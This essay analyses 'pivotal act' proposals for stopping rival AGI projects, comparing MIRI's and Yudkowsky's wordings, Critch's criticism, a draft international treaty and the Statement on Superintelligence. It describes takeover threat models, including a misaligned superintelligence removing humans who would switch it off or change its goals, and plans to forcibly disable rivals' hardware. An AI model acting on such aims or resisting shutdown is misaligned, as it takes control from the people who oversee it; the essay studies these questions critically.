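# Stopping rival AGI projects as the only rule: what a narrow mandate covers and what it leaves out

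## The idea of a plan with one prohibition

Several proposals for surviving advanced artificial intelligence rest on a single prohibition: nobody else may build an AI that could destroy or take over the world. The enforcer, which could be an AI, a company, a state or a coalition of states, is not required to do anything else, such as cure diseases, end wars or decide what sort of future humanity should have. In the best-known illustration, a company builds an AI that reliably does what its operators intend, and uses it to disable every advanced computer chip on Earth. The current version is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting work on superintelligence.

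Much of the thinking and most of the vocabulary behind these plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics of the plans tend to use the same vocabulary.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but people dispute the exact threshold. OpenAI's definition requires AI systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Wikipedia's requires them to match or surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter about the future of AI, compared the two definitions in January 2026 and rejected the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI already. A law that simply banned "AGI" would raise the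 same dispute over which systems count.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* specifies that this includes economic, scientific and military ability. Yudkowsky and others often blur the distinction between AGI and ASI by writing "AGI" for any AI able to destroy the world, which is closer to what the treaty's drafters call ASI. The drafters want to stop short of AGI too, at least the kind that could automate AI research, because they think it might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

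An aligned AI reliably pursues what its operators, or humanity, intend, and alignment is the technical problem of building one. The standard can be low. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that did one pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. In this setting, an AI can count as aligned if it does its job and leaves survivors, even if neither it nor its operators are wise.

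MIRI's argument that a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal starts from the observation that completing long, difficult tasks takes persistence. Stockfish, the chess program, changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops playing to win. An AI that could run a large engineering project would need some of the same persistence. Current training methods reward behaviour that looks right from outside, but developers have no dependable way to set or check an AI's underlying goals. If those goals come out wrong, humans who might switch the AI off, change its goals or compete with it for resources are obstacles, and by assumption the AI is better than they are at removing obstacles.

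MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, which is among the most pessimistic estimates. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, report that many experts put it at around 10%, and argue that even 10% would justify a halt. The case for a prohibition can therefore be made without MIRI's estimate, but it still requires that the risk be large and the loss irreversible.

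The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control. If he is right, a ban that stops everyone else's AI but leaves the enforcer with an aligned AI removes only part of the danger.

### Why one unsafe project is enough

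Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that even if a careful company builds the first AGI, aligns it, and harms nobody, this changes very little by itself. Researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, and the chips that run most AI systems, graphics processing units (GPUs), are everywhere. He writes that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five other projects will be able to as well. Over time, weaker and weaker groups will reach the same point with a smaller share of the world's computing power, and one of them will get alignment wrong or not bother with it.

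Building something harmless would not solve this problem. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but owning one does not prevent a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If the big companies hold back together, they only postpone the date unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Scher and colleagues reason similarly about countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

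These intervals are estimates that nobody can check in advance, but the argument would hold even if they were off by a factor of two or three. It is more open to challenge for assuming that a world with aligned AI could still lose to an unaligned AI that arrived later. Someone who expects many good AI systems to detect and contain one bad one has much less reason to think a single lapse would be fatal, and so less reason to want a worldwide prohibition. Yudkowsky thinks that anything strong enough to stop the later projects is itself dangerous to build, and that the weak, safe measures people suggest would not stop them.

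### Pivotal acts

An action that stops rival AGI projects is called a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky's definition, on Arbital's *Pivotal act* page, is much broader and covers any action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later." The term appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. According to the post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread only after 2020, and quickly once MIRI had published a series of conversations in 2021, with most people learning it from context and never reading the page.

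Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch and should not. When a debate shows that a project matters less than its supporters hoped, they will look for a roundabout way in which it is still relevant. His example is a researcher who applies for an AI safety grant to study truck drivers put out of work by self-driving vehicles. Unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostile countries would find it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Each link might hold, but the study would still be one small influence among a great many, and the danger from AI would be unchanged.

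He contrasts this with an AI, limited in other ways, that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years of working time per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working far faster than the rest of the world, and the best strategy from then on would be quite different from the one before.

Arbital also illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and the many other cards are lesser inventions, such as voice assistants and chess programs. Dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops it permanently. Adding another ordinary card or dealing 1% more slowly makes no significant difference. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the game would continue.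 Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would matter enormously, but Yudkowsky does not assume that it would be good, since it would also rule out the red aces.

"Pivotal" originally applied to any event that decided the fate of the world, including its destruction. This was confusing because people who asked for the easiest pivotal act wanted ways to save the world, and ways to destroy it are presumably easier to find. In late 2021 the page was revised to match researchers' usage. "Pivotal act" now meant only the good events, "existential catastrophe" meant the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" covered both.

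The page's candidates for a pivotal act are:

- enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively smarter than any unenhanced person;
- using a limited AGI to upload human minds (copy them into software) and run them at speeds closer to an AI's;
- using a limited AGI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage;
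- using a limited AGI to design or deploy nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the other items.

Stopping rival projects is one of four entries in the category. Two others, enhancement and uploading, prohibit nothing. They would give humanity better or faster thinkers, who would then have to find a way to deal with the rivals. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market all fall outside the category. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is only a borderline case, so a prohibition that takes the form of a treaty may be borderline too.

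In common use, "pivotal act" has come to mean only the third entry. *AGI Ruin* describes a pivotal act as one that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes acquaintances who argue, sometimes jokingly, that the best or only way to reduce existential risk is for a team with an aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if without violence. Critch thinks their arguments are flawed and that the intention itself harms institutions that adopt it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes reaching the same safety through many acts by many people and institutions, though he grants that this requires more coordination.

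Others have stretched the term differently, to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one defender of the concept argues that a delay can qualify if a second plan makes use of it. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if another project would secure a good outcome provided humanity survived six years after AGI. Without a second plan, the delay has to last as long as anyone needs, and the same test applies to a prohibition.

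A critic in that discussion would rather drop the concept, because it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence, each of which stops some failures from spreading, and the critic expects most AI safety to come from similar work. The defender replies that AGI is a new kind of event, and that we can't tell from a rule of thumb about complex systems when a case is an exception. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but it doesn't show that a single act or a single rule would be enough.

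### The acute risk period

A pivotal act that works by prohibition would end the "acute risk period", the time during which someone could suddenly cause an existential catastrophe, especially with AGI. In a fundraising post that also set out its strategy, MIRI (2017) reasons backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody knows yet what such a future looks like, and anyone who tried to fix it in haste would probably make terrible mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to learn and decide. Someone must first end the acute risk period, and MIRI thought the most likely means was a technology developed with the help of an early, limited AGI.

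On this account, the prohibition gives people time to solve full alignment and choose a future later. A defender can reasonably say that those tasks are not the enforcer's responsibility. But the period before they are done must still be stable, and free enough that people can use it to think.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

Writers on these plans call several different things minimal or limited, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

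MIRI hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", one with the fewest capabilities that would end the acute risk period. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to the bare minimum, because each extra capability adds another point of failure. He was correcting readers who thought the phrase meant an AGI with the least alignment work its builders could get away with. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans and prefers the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI.

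An enforcer with a narrow mandate has only one prohibition to enforce. It stops other people from building dangerous AI and is not obliged to stop anything else.

The third is how long the ban lasts, which might be two years or fifty. Scher and colleagues expect that theirs could last for decades. They cite a public statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

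A plan can be minimal in one respect and demanding in another. Disabling all the world's chips would enforce only one rule, but the AI that did it would have to be extremely capable. The proposed treaty requires no superhuman AI, but it would need inspectors, limits on research and a lot of patience.

The short list of prohibitions nonetheless depends on the other two kinds of restraint. A narrow mandate limits what the enforcer has to do, but not what it is able to do. If its tool is an AGI that can find and destroy hardware anywhere, the operators could use it against many other targets. *Task AGI*, a reference page on AIs that carry out limited orders, calls this their obvious disadvantage, because the temptation to misuse such a system lasts as long as people are using it. One rule about AI may be enough for two years, but over fifty the enforcer's leadership will change, algorithms may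 improve until small stocks of chips are dangerous, and somebody may invent a different weapon that the rule doesn't cover.

To judge when one prohibition is enough, a reader first needs to know what the plan forbids, whom it binds and what would end it. The next question is why it stops at one rule when other dangers are obvious. Could the ban be enforced by disabling every advanced chip, or would a determined rival get around that? Could a treaty between suspicious governments work instead? Who enforces the ban, and who could stop the enforcer? If the ban holds, what harm could people do with the AI it permits? Will the rule still be adequate when new technologies arrive, or when the time comes to lift it?

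## Wording the prohibition: what exactly is forbidden, to whom and for how long

People who argue about these plans usually use a phrase such as "stop the other projects" rather than quoting a rule, and assume that everyone understands it the same way. At least seven published wordings are specific enough to compare. Two of them, the draft treaty and a public statement, are proposed for governments to adopt. The others are an entry in a list, a design principle, two online comments and a critic's summary of a position he rejects, so it would be unfair to read them as statutes. But people treat all these wordings as descriptions of the same plan, and taken literally they forbid quite different things.

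### Where the wordings come from

Arbital's list of pivotal acts includes using a limited AGI to prevent "the origin of all hostile superintelligences". In the minimality principle, Yudkowsky gives the first AGI the job of "preventing immediately following AGIs from destroying the world six months later". Arbital's wording would forbid a hostile superintelligence even if its builders had securely confined it. Yudkowsky's would not, because it only forbids AGIs from destroying the world.

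The most concrete wording is in an online comment about nanomachines that "melt all the GPU farms" and prevent anyone from building a new system "with more than 1 networked GPU". According to the comment, this would count as pivotal because it suspends AGI development indefinitely "pending an unlock". The writer is almost certainly Yudkowsky, since burning GPUs is his stock example in *AGI Ruin* and he replied in the first person when another reader questioned the comment. He said that he talks about melting all GPUs because it is unrealistic, and that he could see a less difficult act, which he didn't describe. The comment is therefore better read as an illustration than as a proposal.

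In his essay against pivotal act intentions, Critch describes the plan as using safe AGI to "forcibly (even if nonviolently) shut down all other AGI projects". He reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously advocated it. By force he means methods that violate private property or the norms of public communication, or threaten to. His examples include hacking competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and flooding the media with campaigns against them. At one point he writes "A(G)I", which leaves it unclear whether ordinary AI projects would also have to close.

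*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which analyses the book's argument, quotes a treaty article under which each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence" (ASI). Parties must also not permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows which further step would produce ASI. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains the same commitments but uses "does not" instead of "shall not".

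Scher and colleagues cite the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets two conditions for lifting the ban. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of legal personality for AI, reports about 68,000 signatories.

In a comment from November 2021, a writer who is apparently Rob Bensinger says he edited Arbital's page after checking with Yudkowsky. He says that when people use the word "pivotal", they are usually asking about acts that end the acute risk period. In brackets, he explains that this means making sure random people "can't suddenly kill everyone with AGI or bioweapons or what-have-you". He mentions bioweapons only in passing, while complaining about Arbital's old definition.

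| Wording | What it bans | Who is exempt | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile superintelligences: Arbital | An outcome: a hostile superintelligence comes into existence | Anyone whose AI is not hostile or not superintelligent | Temporarily, "in the nice case" | Not stated |
| No world-destroying successors: Yudkowsky | An outcome: a later AGI destroys the world | The first AGI | Not stated; six months is how soon the danger arrives | Not stated |
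| No networked GPUs: Yudkowsky's comment | Chips: GPU farms, and new systems with more than one networked GPU | Single GPUs and other kinds of chip | Indefinitely | An "unlock", by someone unnamed |
| No other AGI projects: Critch's description | Projects, whatever stage they have reached | The enforcer's own project | Not stated | Not stated |
| Draft treaty: Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, and the training, research and unmonitored chips that could lead to it | No country; existing AI, small training runs and many specialised uses stay legal | No fixed term, potentially decades | Safety conditions still open to negotiation |
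| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nobody | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| No sudden killing of everyone: Bensinger's gloss | An ability: any means by which random people could suddenly kill everyone | Anyone who is not a "random" person | Not stated | Not stated |

### Banning an outcome or an activity

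A ban on an outcome directly addresses what people fear, but the enforcer has to know beforehand which AI would turn out hostile or lethal. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. An enforcer who waits for proof may be killed before getting it, so in practice the enforcer would have to forbid much more than the outcome itself.

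The draft treaty's working definition of superintelligence is an AI superhuman enough to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the treaty adds a presumption that AI development which breaks the training limits and lacks the coalition's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that broke those limits to build a better translation program would be treated like one trying to build superintelligence. That is harsh on the company, but a ban that required proof of intent would be easy to get around.

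The drafters also explain why they couldn't copy the wording of older treaties. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people. It does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, and the drafters want to prevent accidents too. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the nuclear powers promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them anyway. The drafters think a single breach would be intolerable with superintelligence, so parties to their agreement must support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries outside it.

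Lawyers will find problems with any of these definitions. *From Slaves to Synths* doubts that law can easily define in computational terms how closely a machine must resemble a human mind before it becomes illegal, and warns that prohibition may push development underground or offshore. The treaty avoids the question of resemblance by limiting the computation used in training, which inspectors can measure. As algorithms improve, however, the limit can become a less accurate guide to which systems are dangerous.

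A reader can also accept that the danger is real and still prefer another wording. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* observes that the book makes a much fuller case for the catastrophe than for its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert it and that governments must enact one now.

### How long, and until what

Four of the seven wordings contain no test for ending the ban, and the GPU comment has only the word "unlock". This is a serious gap because whoever controls the unlock decides when anyone else may build AGI, and the comment doesn't specify who that is or what they would need to see before lifting the ban.

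Duration came up in the same discussion, after someone proposed launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. Another participant replied that this would be big but not pivotal, since a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms until the old chips were enough. The proposer answered that if AI would otherwise kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. The arithmetic is right, but it supports a ten-year delay only if ten years would be enough to solve alignment, which neither of them could know. A ban that lapses when the factories reopen is a different rule from one that lasts until somebody lifts it, even if enforcing either would destroy the same machines on the first day.

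Scher and colleagues give the fullest account of how the restrictions might end. They suggest that governments might lift them once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods work, there are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. World leaders might also want progress first on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. A treaty that prohibits only one thing may therefore have to stay in force until governments have dealt with several other problems. A member country can withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries may still act against it if it then tries to build superintelligence.

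The Statement on Superintelligence has the clearest exit conditions of the seven. It names nobody to decide when they have been met.

### Six test cases

Suppose a rival company starts a large training run that could produce AGI. A government begins a similar project in secret, and an open-source group tries to do the same with hardware its members can afford. Someone uses an AI that the ban permits to design a pathogen that could kill everyone. A laboratory scans a human brain in enough detail to run it as software (whole-brain emulation). Finally, the enforcer starts building a more capable AI than the one it has. The table shows whether each wording, read literally, would forbid these things, leaving aside whether anyone could detect or stop them.

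| Wording | Rival company | Secret state project | Open-source group | Pathogen designed with permitted AI | Whole-brain emulation | Enforcer's next AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile superintelligences | If the result is hostile | If the result is hostile | If the result is hostile | No | If it leads to a hostile superintelligence | If the result is hostile |
| No world-destroying successors | If the result is lethal | If the result is lethal | If the result is lethal | No | Unclear | If the result is lethal |
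| No networked GPUs | Yes | Yes | If it networks GPUs | No | If it needs networked GPUs | Yes, until the unlock |
| No other AGI projects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Above the limits | No | If it advances toward superintelligence | Yes, unless the treaty's leaders change the rule |
| Statement on Superintelligence | If it is developing superintelligence | If it is developing superintelligence | If it is developing superintelligence | No | If it is a way of developing superintelligence | If it would be superintelligent |
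| No sudden killing of everyone | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If it gives people the means | No |

The company and the open-source group are the cases these plans were meant for. The passage from *AGI Ruin* that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* mentions both. Burning all GPUs would stop Facebook AI Research, a corporate laboratory, from destroying the world six months later. If only that laboratory were stopped, "some eager open-source collaborative" might do it a year later instead. Every wording can cover both, but those that ban an outcome depend on a condition that the rival will dispute. A company that has spent years on its AI presumably believes the result will be friendly. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, it could also keep working by promising to stop at human-level AGI, whereas the treaty would halt the work earlier.

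Open-source developers would keep some freedom under the treaty. They could carry out small training runs without permission, and the drafters concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using models that are already public. The treaty would forbid only large amounts of further training on those models. If a group linked thousands of home computers, each with one GPU, people could dispute whether an internet connection makes them "networked" under the GPU rule.

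A prohibition can easily be worded to cover secret state projects, but Scher and colleagues name covert projects inside member countries as one of the two main threats to their agreement, along with countries that never join. Bensinger's gloss handles this case poorly, because "random people" doesn't naturally describe a government. Nuclear powers can already kill enormous numbers of people, so someone could read the gloss as denying that power only to everyone else. Bensinger probably didn't mean that, because an unaligned AGI would be just as deadly if a defence ministry built it.

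Only the gloss forbids the pathogen, because the AI that helped design it isn't superintelligent, wasn't trained illegally and runs on permitted hardware. Melting the GPU farms would incidentally remove the large models that most people use, but a small model on a single GPU would survive. Scher and colleagues list novel biological weapons among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive such dangers, and they concentrate on AI that could take control permanently. Even the gloss wouldn't forbid designing a pathogen that could kill a hundred million people but not everyone.

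The wordings differ less predictably on whole-brain emulation. Arbital lists uploading as a pivotal act, but its list of catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that researchers work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, which quickly leads to an unaligned AI modelled on the brain. The same scanner could produce either result. The GPU rule might block both, including Yudkowsky's example of fifty uploaded researchers, if running them took more than one networked GPU. A rule of "no other AGI projects" would cover uploading only if a copied person, who matches humans at cognitive work because she is human, counts as an AI. The treaty defines AI broadly enough to include her, and the drafters mention connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as a field they might later restrict.

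Whether the prohibition covers the enforcer depends on the exact wording. Critch's description covers only "other" projects, so the enforcer may continue its own. A rule against "all" hostile superintelligences would include one the enforcer built, and a rule against AGIs "following" the first would include the enforcer's second, but in both cases the enforcer would presumably judge its own work. The treaty binds the United States and China along with everyone else, but as the first members of its executive council, they could amend it if both consented, and no other country could veto the change. The gloss places no restriction on an enforcer unless it is a random member of the public.

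### How much wider the gloss is

An enforcer of a ban on rival AGI has to watch chips, data centres and a limited number of AI researchers. If it also had to stop people from killing everyone with bioweapons "or what-have-you", it would need to watch biology laboratories, companies that make DNA to order, and each new technology that turned out to be lethal enough, since "what-have-you" has no limit. Such an enforcer would be close to the unified world government with powerful monitoring that Arbital calls a borderline case.

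Some arguments about whether the mandate is too narrow arise because people have different wordings in mind. A critic thinking of the GPU comment or the treaty might complain that stopping rival AGI would leave a terrorist free to release an engineered plague. A defender thinking of the gloss might reply that the whole purpose is to end the acute risk period, plagues included. The same confusion can make the mandate seem too broad. Someone who fears inspectors in every biology laboratory is objecting to the gloss, since the treaty proposes no such inspections.

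Agreeing on a wording would end those disputes, but people would still disagree about what an enforcer should do. If the mandate covers only rival AGI, its defenders need to say who will deal with the plague, and if it covers everything in the gloss, they can no longer claim that it is small. They could answer that Bensinger was describing a goal and that a ban on rival AGI is one step towards it. That is a fair reading, but it means that stopping every rival project would not by itself end the acute risk period.

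## Why defenders keep the mandate small

Defenders of a narrow mandate give two reasons for leaving other dangers out of it. Each extra capability the first AGI needs makes it more dangerous to build, and people hurrying to prevent a catastrophe are in a bad position to make any other irreversible decision. Both reasons come from MIRI and usually appear together, but they don't rule out the same things.

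### The least dangerous thinking

The minimality principle, which Yudkowsky also calls the "Principle of Least Everything", is based on the claim that when people build the first sufficiently advanced AI, making it slightly more powerful also makes it slightly more dangerous. The first AGI should therefore use the least dangerous plan available for stopping later ones.

Yudkowsky judges how dangerous a plan is by what the AI has to think, rather than by physical effects such as how much property it destroys. A plan with alarming physical steps could be safer than a peaceful one if the AI needs only a limited kind of engineering to carry it out. An AI that talked every government into stopping AGI projects would break nothing, but it would have to be extraordinarily good at manipulating people. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the builders of an AI that can treat humans as manipulable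 machinery have to get alignment right on the first try.

He applies the same principle to the AGI's own reasoning. Suppose it is dangerous for an AGI to search every possible domain for ways to achieve a goal. It may sometimes have to, so its builders can't simply forbid such searches. They could design it so that routine operations search within one domain, while wider searches are rare and visible to the programmers. The AI would need permission for each wider search, and the operators would check the results before it went any further. An AI designing a water pump would look for answers in mechanical engineering, and would have to ask before it looked anywhere else.

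The principle is harder to apply when two plans need quite different abilities. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one commenter suggests having an AGI build fast, accurate emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. The commenter wants acts that are less destructive than melting GPUs and, more importantly, "less difficult to align". Emulation is clearly less destructive, but it is unclear whether it is easier to align. The AGI would have to understand brains well enough to copy a person, and planners applying the principle have no way to measure that ability against the ability to track down chips.

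### MIRI's eight steps

The backward reasoning of MIRI (2017) has eight steps, each the likeliest route MIRI could see to the one before:

1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about.
2. To do that, it needs a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem for AI that acts on its own.
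3. Before the stable period can start, somebody has to end the acute risk period.
4. Ending it takes a technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology in time is to use task-directed AGI, which completes limited jobs, to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. That requires a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities the job needs.
7. The project that builds it needs a long enough lead over its rivals to spend a lot of time on safety, and its developers need to understand what problems each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
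8. To have that understanding, leading developers must steer early towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI didn't specify who would do this. It thought AGI might come from anything between a small Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. But the project would need tight security, closed research, a commitment to the common good and trustworthy command. Bensinger later explained, in the discussion under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, that trustworthy command meant a leadership that fully understood the danger. Non-technical managers would have no power to interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. It also expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to align after they were built, if anyone could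 align them at all, so the choice of approach matters early.

Bensinger explained that the eight steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not MIRI's own plan of work, as some readers had thought. To refute them, a critic would have to find a likelier route to the same outcome. Showing that a minimal aligned AGI is unlikely isn't enough, because MIRI never predicted that anyone would succeed. MIRI granted that other routes existed and deserved some of the world's effort, but it thought them less probable and didn't say what they were.

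The fourth step, that ending the acute risk period requires a technology, is the easiest to question. The fifth is that AGI will arrive before any other technology that could do it. Both steps leave out the possibility that governments might end the period by agreement, the route MIRI later chose.

### Leaving the future open

Defenders of the narrow mandate base their case against a broader one on MIRI's warning about fixing the long-run future in haste. People could choose the wrong goal or carry out a good one badly, and in an emergency they have to act before they have finished thinking.

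A company with an aligned AGI might know that several careless rivals are a few months behind. It could use the AGI only to stop them, or it could also reorganise the world according to its founders' philosophy, because it might never get another chance. MIRI advises stopping the rivals and leaving any larger changes to people with more time. A defender of pivotal acts, apparently Bensinger, put this more strongly under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. He would regard locking in humanity's current, flawed understanding of what is good as a massive existential catastrophe.

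MIRI seems to have come to this view gradually. One reader told Bensinger that MIRI had once favoured building a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues humanity's good on its own initiative, but had switched to building a task-directed AGI first without explaining why. The fear of lock-in at least partly explains the switch, since a Sovereign built in a hurry would act on its builders' mistakes.

This argument is persuasive against an enforcer with grand ambitions, but much less so against one with two prohibitions instead of one. A rule against releasing engineered plagues doesn't commit anybody to a theory of the good life, and hardly any moral tradition would object to it. A defender who wants to leave plagues out has to rely on the technical argument that policing laboratories would demand more from the AI. That may be true, but an AI able to find and disable chips anywhere in the world might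 need little extra ability to find a laboratory. A better answer may be that adding one reasonable prohibition at a time has no obvious stopping point, and each addition gives the enforcer another reason to keep its powers.

### "Minimal" does not mean careless

MIRI updated its original post with Bensinger's correction that a "minimal aligned AGI" is not a "minimally aligned" one. A developer who confused the two might assume everyone was safe because the system was weak.

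One reader asked Bensinger about a less reckless version of this, in which developers work hard on safety and, if a problem remains that they expect to appear only at higher levels of capability, run the system below those levels. He replied that a project that relied on this very much for its first AGI would probably be in a really bad state. He wants a system that optimises no harder than it has to and fails safely if it turns out to be far more capable than its builders intended. An AI that doesn't even search for solutions to problems its operators don't want solved seems workable to him. He has less faith in one that searches but fails only because it lacks the hardware.

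Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a minimal intelligence. Someone who understands arithmetic can build a perfect adding machine, the commenter argued, and someone who doesn't will build a hopeless one, so it is hard to picture a minimal one. If there were a simple algorithm for maximally efficient intelligence, the first AGI might be maximally efficient from the start. The long series of partly capable AI systems since then counts against this. But the comment does reveal an assumption that developers can add or leave out capabilities separately. Companies train large AI models on very general data and then find out what the models can do, so they may not know how to make one that is brilliant at engineering and useless at deception.

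### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act would work

Yudkowsky calls an AI "passively safe" if it is too weak to do serious harm even when its builders have made mistakes. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that no passively safe AI could prevent every other AGI from coming into existence. So even if less capability is safer, in his view developers cannot stop their rivals by choosing a task so easy that any AI able to do it would be harmless.

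He argues that if people could stop all future AGI projects with their present abilities, they wouldn't need an AGI to do it. They can't, because those running the projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. They would therefore have to rely on a system that can do things they could not work out how to do themselves, and such a system is too capable for weakness to make it safe. He gives the example of letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to provide scientifically literate arguments about everything, which might improve public debate but wouldn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

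Eliezer Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as a mild overestimate of how much power an AI would need to stop rival AGI projects. He wouldn't choose that act himself, because nanomachines would have to hunt for chips in an extremely complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He also says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of what people will discuss politely, so he uses an exaggerated example to describe the scale without advocating anything. Whatever the real minimum is, he expects it to require a dangerous level of ability in a dangerous domain.

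This argument falls short of a proof. It rests partly on a report that people have searched for a weak pivotal act and found none. Yudkowsky adds that there was never any reason for one to exist. The argument also depends on who opposes the plan. Governments and companies that refuse to stop today might agree after a frightening accident, and diplomats and inspectors could then do what had been impossible, without AGI. The treaty that MIRI staff proposed in 2025 depends on such a change. It also takes the minimality principle about as far as it can go, since a plan that uses no AGI requires no dangerous thinking from one.

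An AI can also be better than any human at a task without being dangerous. AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, does this much better than people could by hand, and nobody worries that it will seize power. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that predicting protein shapes doesn't stop rival laboratories either, but someone hoping for a safe plan might combine several specialised tools with a lot of human effort. To rule that out, he needs to show that the abilities required to stop rivals can't be separated from the ones people fear.

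### Whether a narrow task is easier to align

An AI that only has to disable chips doesn't need to know what makes a human life go well, so a narrow task spares its builders one enormous problem. But Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment, and he thinks the hard part is getting a powerful AGI to leave any survivors. That is almost as hard when the AI has only one job, so by his standard a narrow task helps little.

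One reason is that useful abilities carry over from one task to others. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method that works for red cars works for blue cars too. Likewise, an AI that can design machines to destroy chips can design machines to destroy other things. Its builders would be running an AI that could kill everybody and relying on its design to stop it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

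He also thinks the task would be nearly impossible to rehearse. Developers make an AI reliable by letting it attempt something many times and correcting it, which works when failures are harmless and use few resources. They couldn't let it fail a thousand times at burning all the world's GPUs, because people would notice, even setting aside what could happen if the AI's goals were wrong. So the AI would have to learn from safer tasks that use fewer resources, then succeed at something very unlike them. Both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over, and the developers would learn whether they had only when they ran the system for real.

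In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks this misdescribes how AI will do large projects. He expects developers to train early systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in big collaborations that involve many humans at first and fewer later. Such a collaboration would build a difficult machine through thousands of ordinary design and testing steps, each similar to work the AI had practised. People could also check the steps, since Christiano believes that verifying research or engineering is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He also sees no reason for developers to jump suddenly from training a weak AI to using a strong one, because they can keep training it as its abilities gradually increase.

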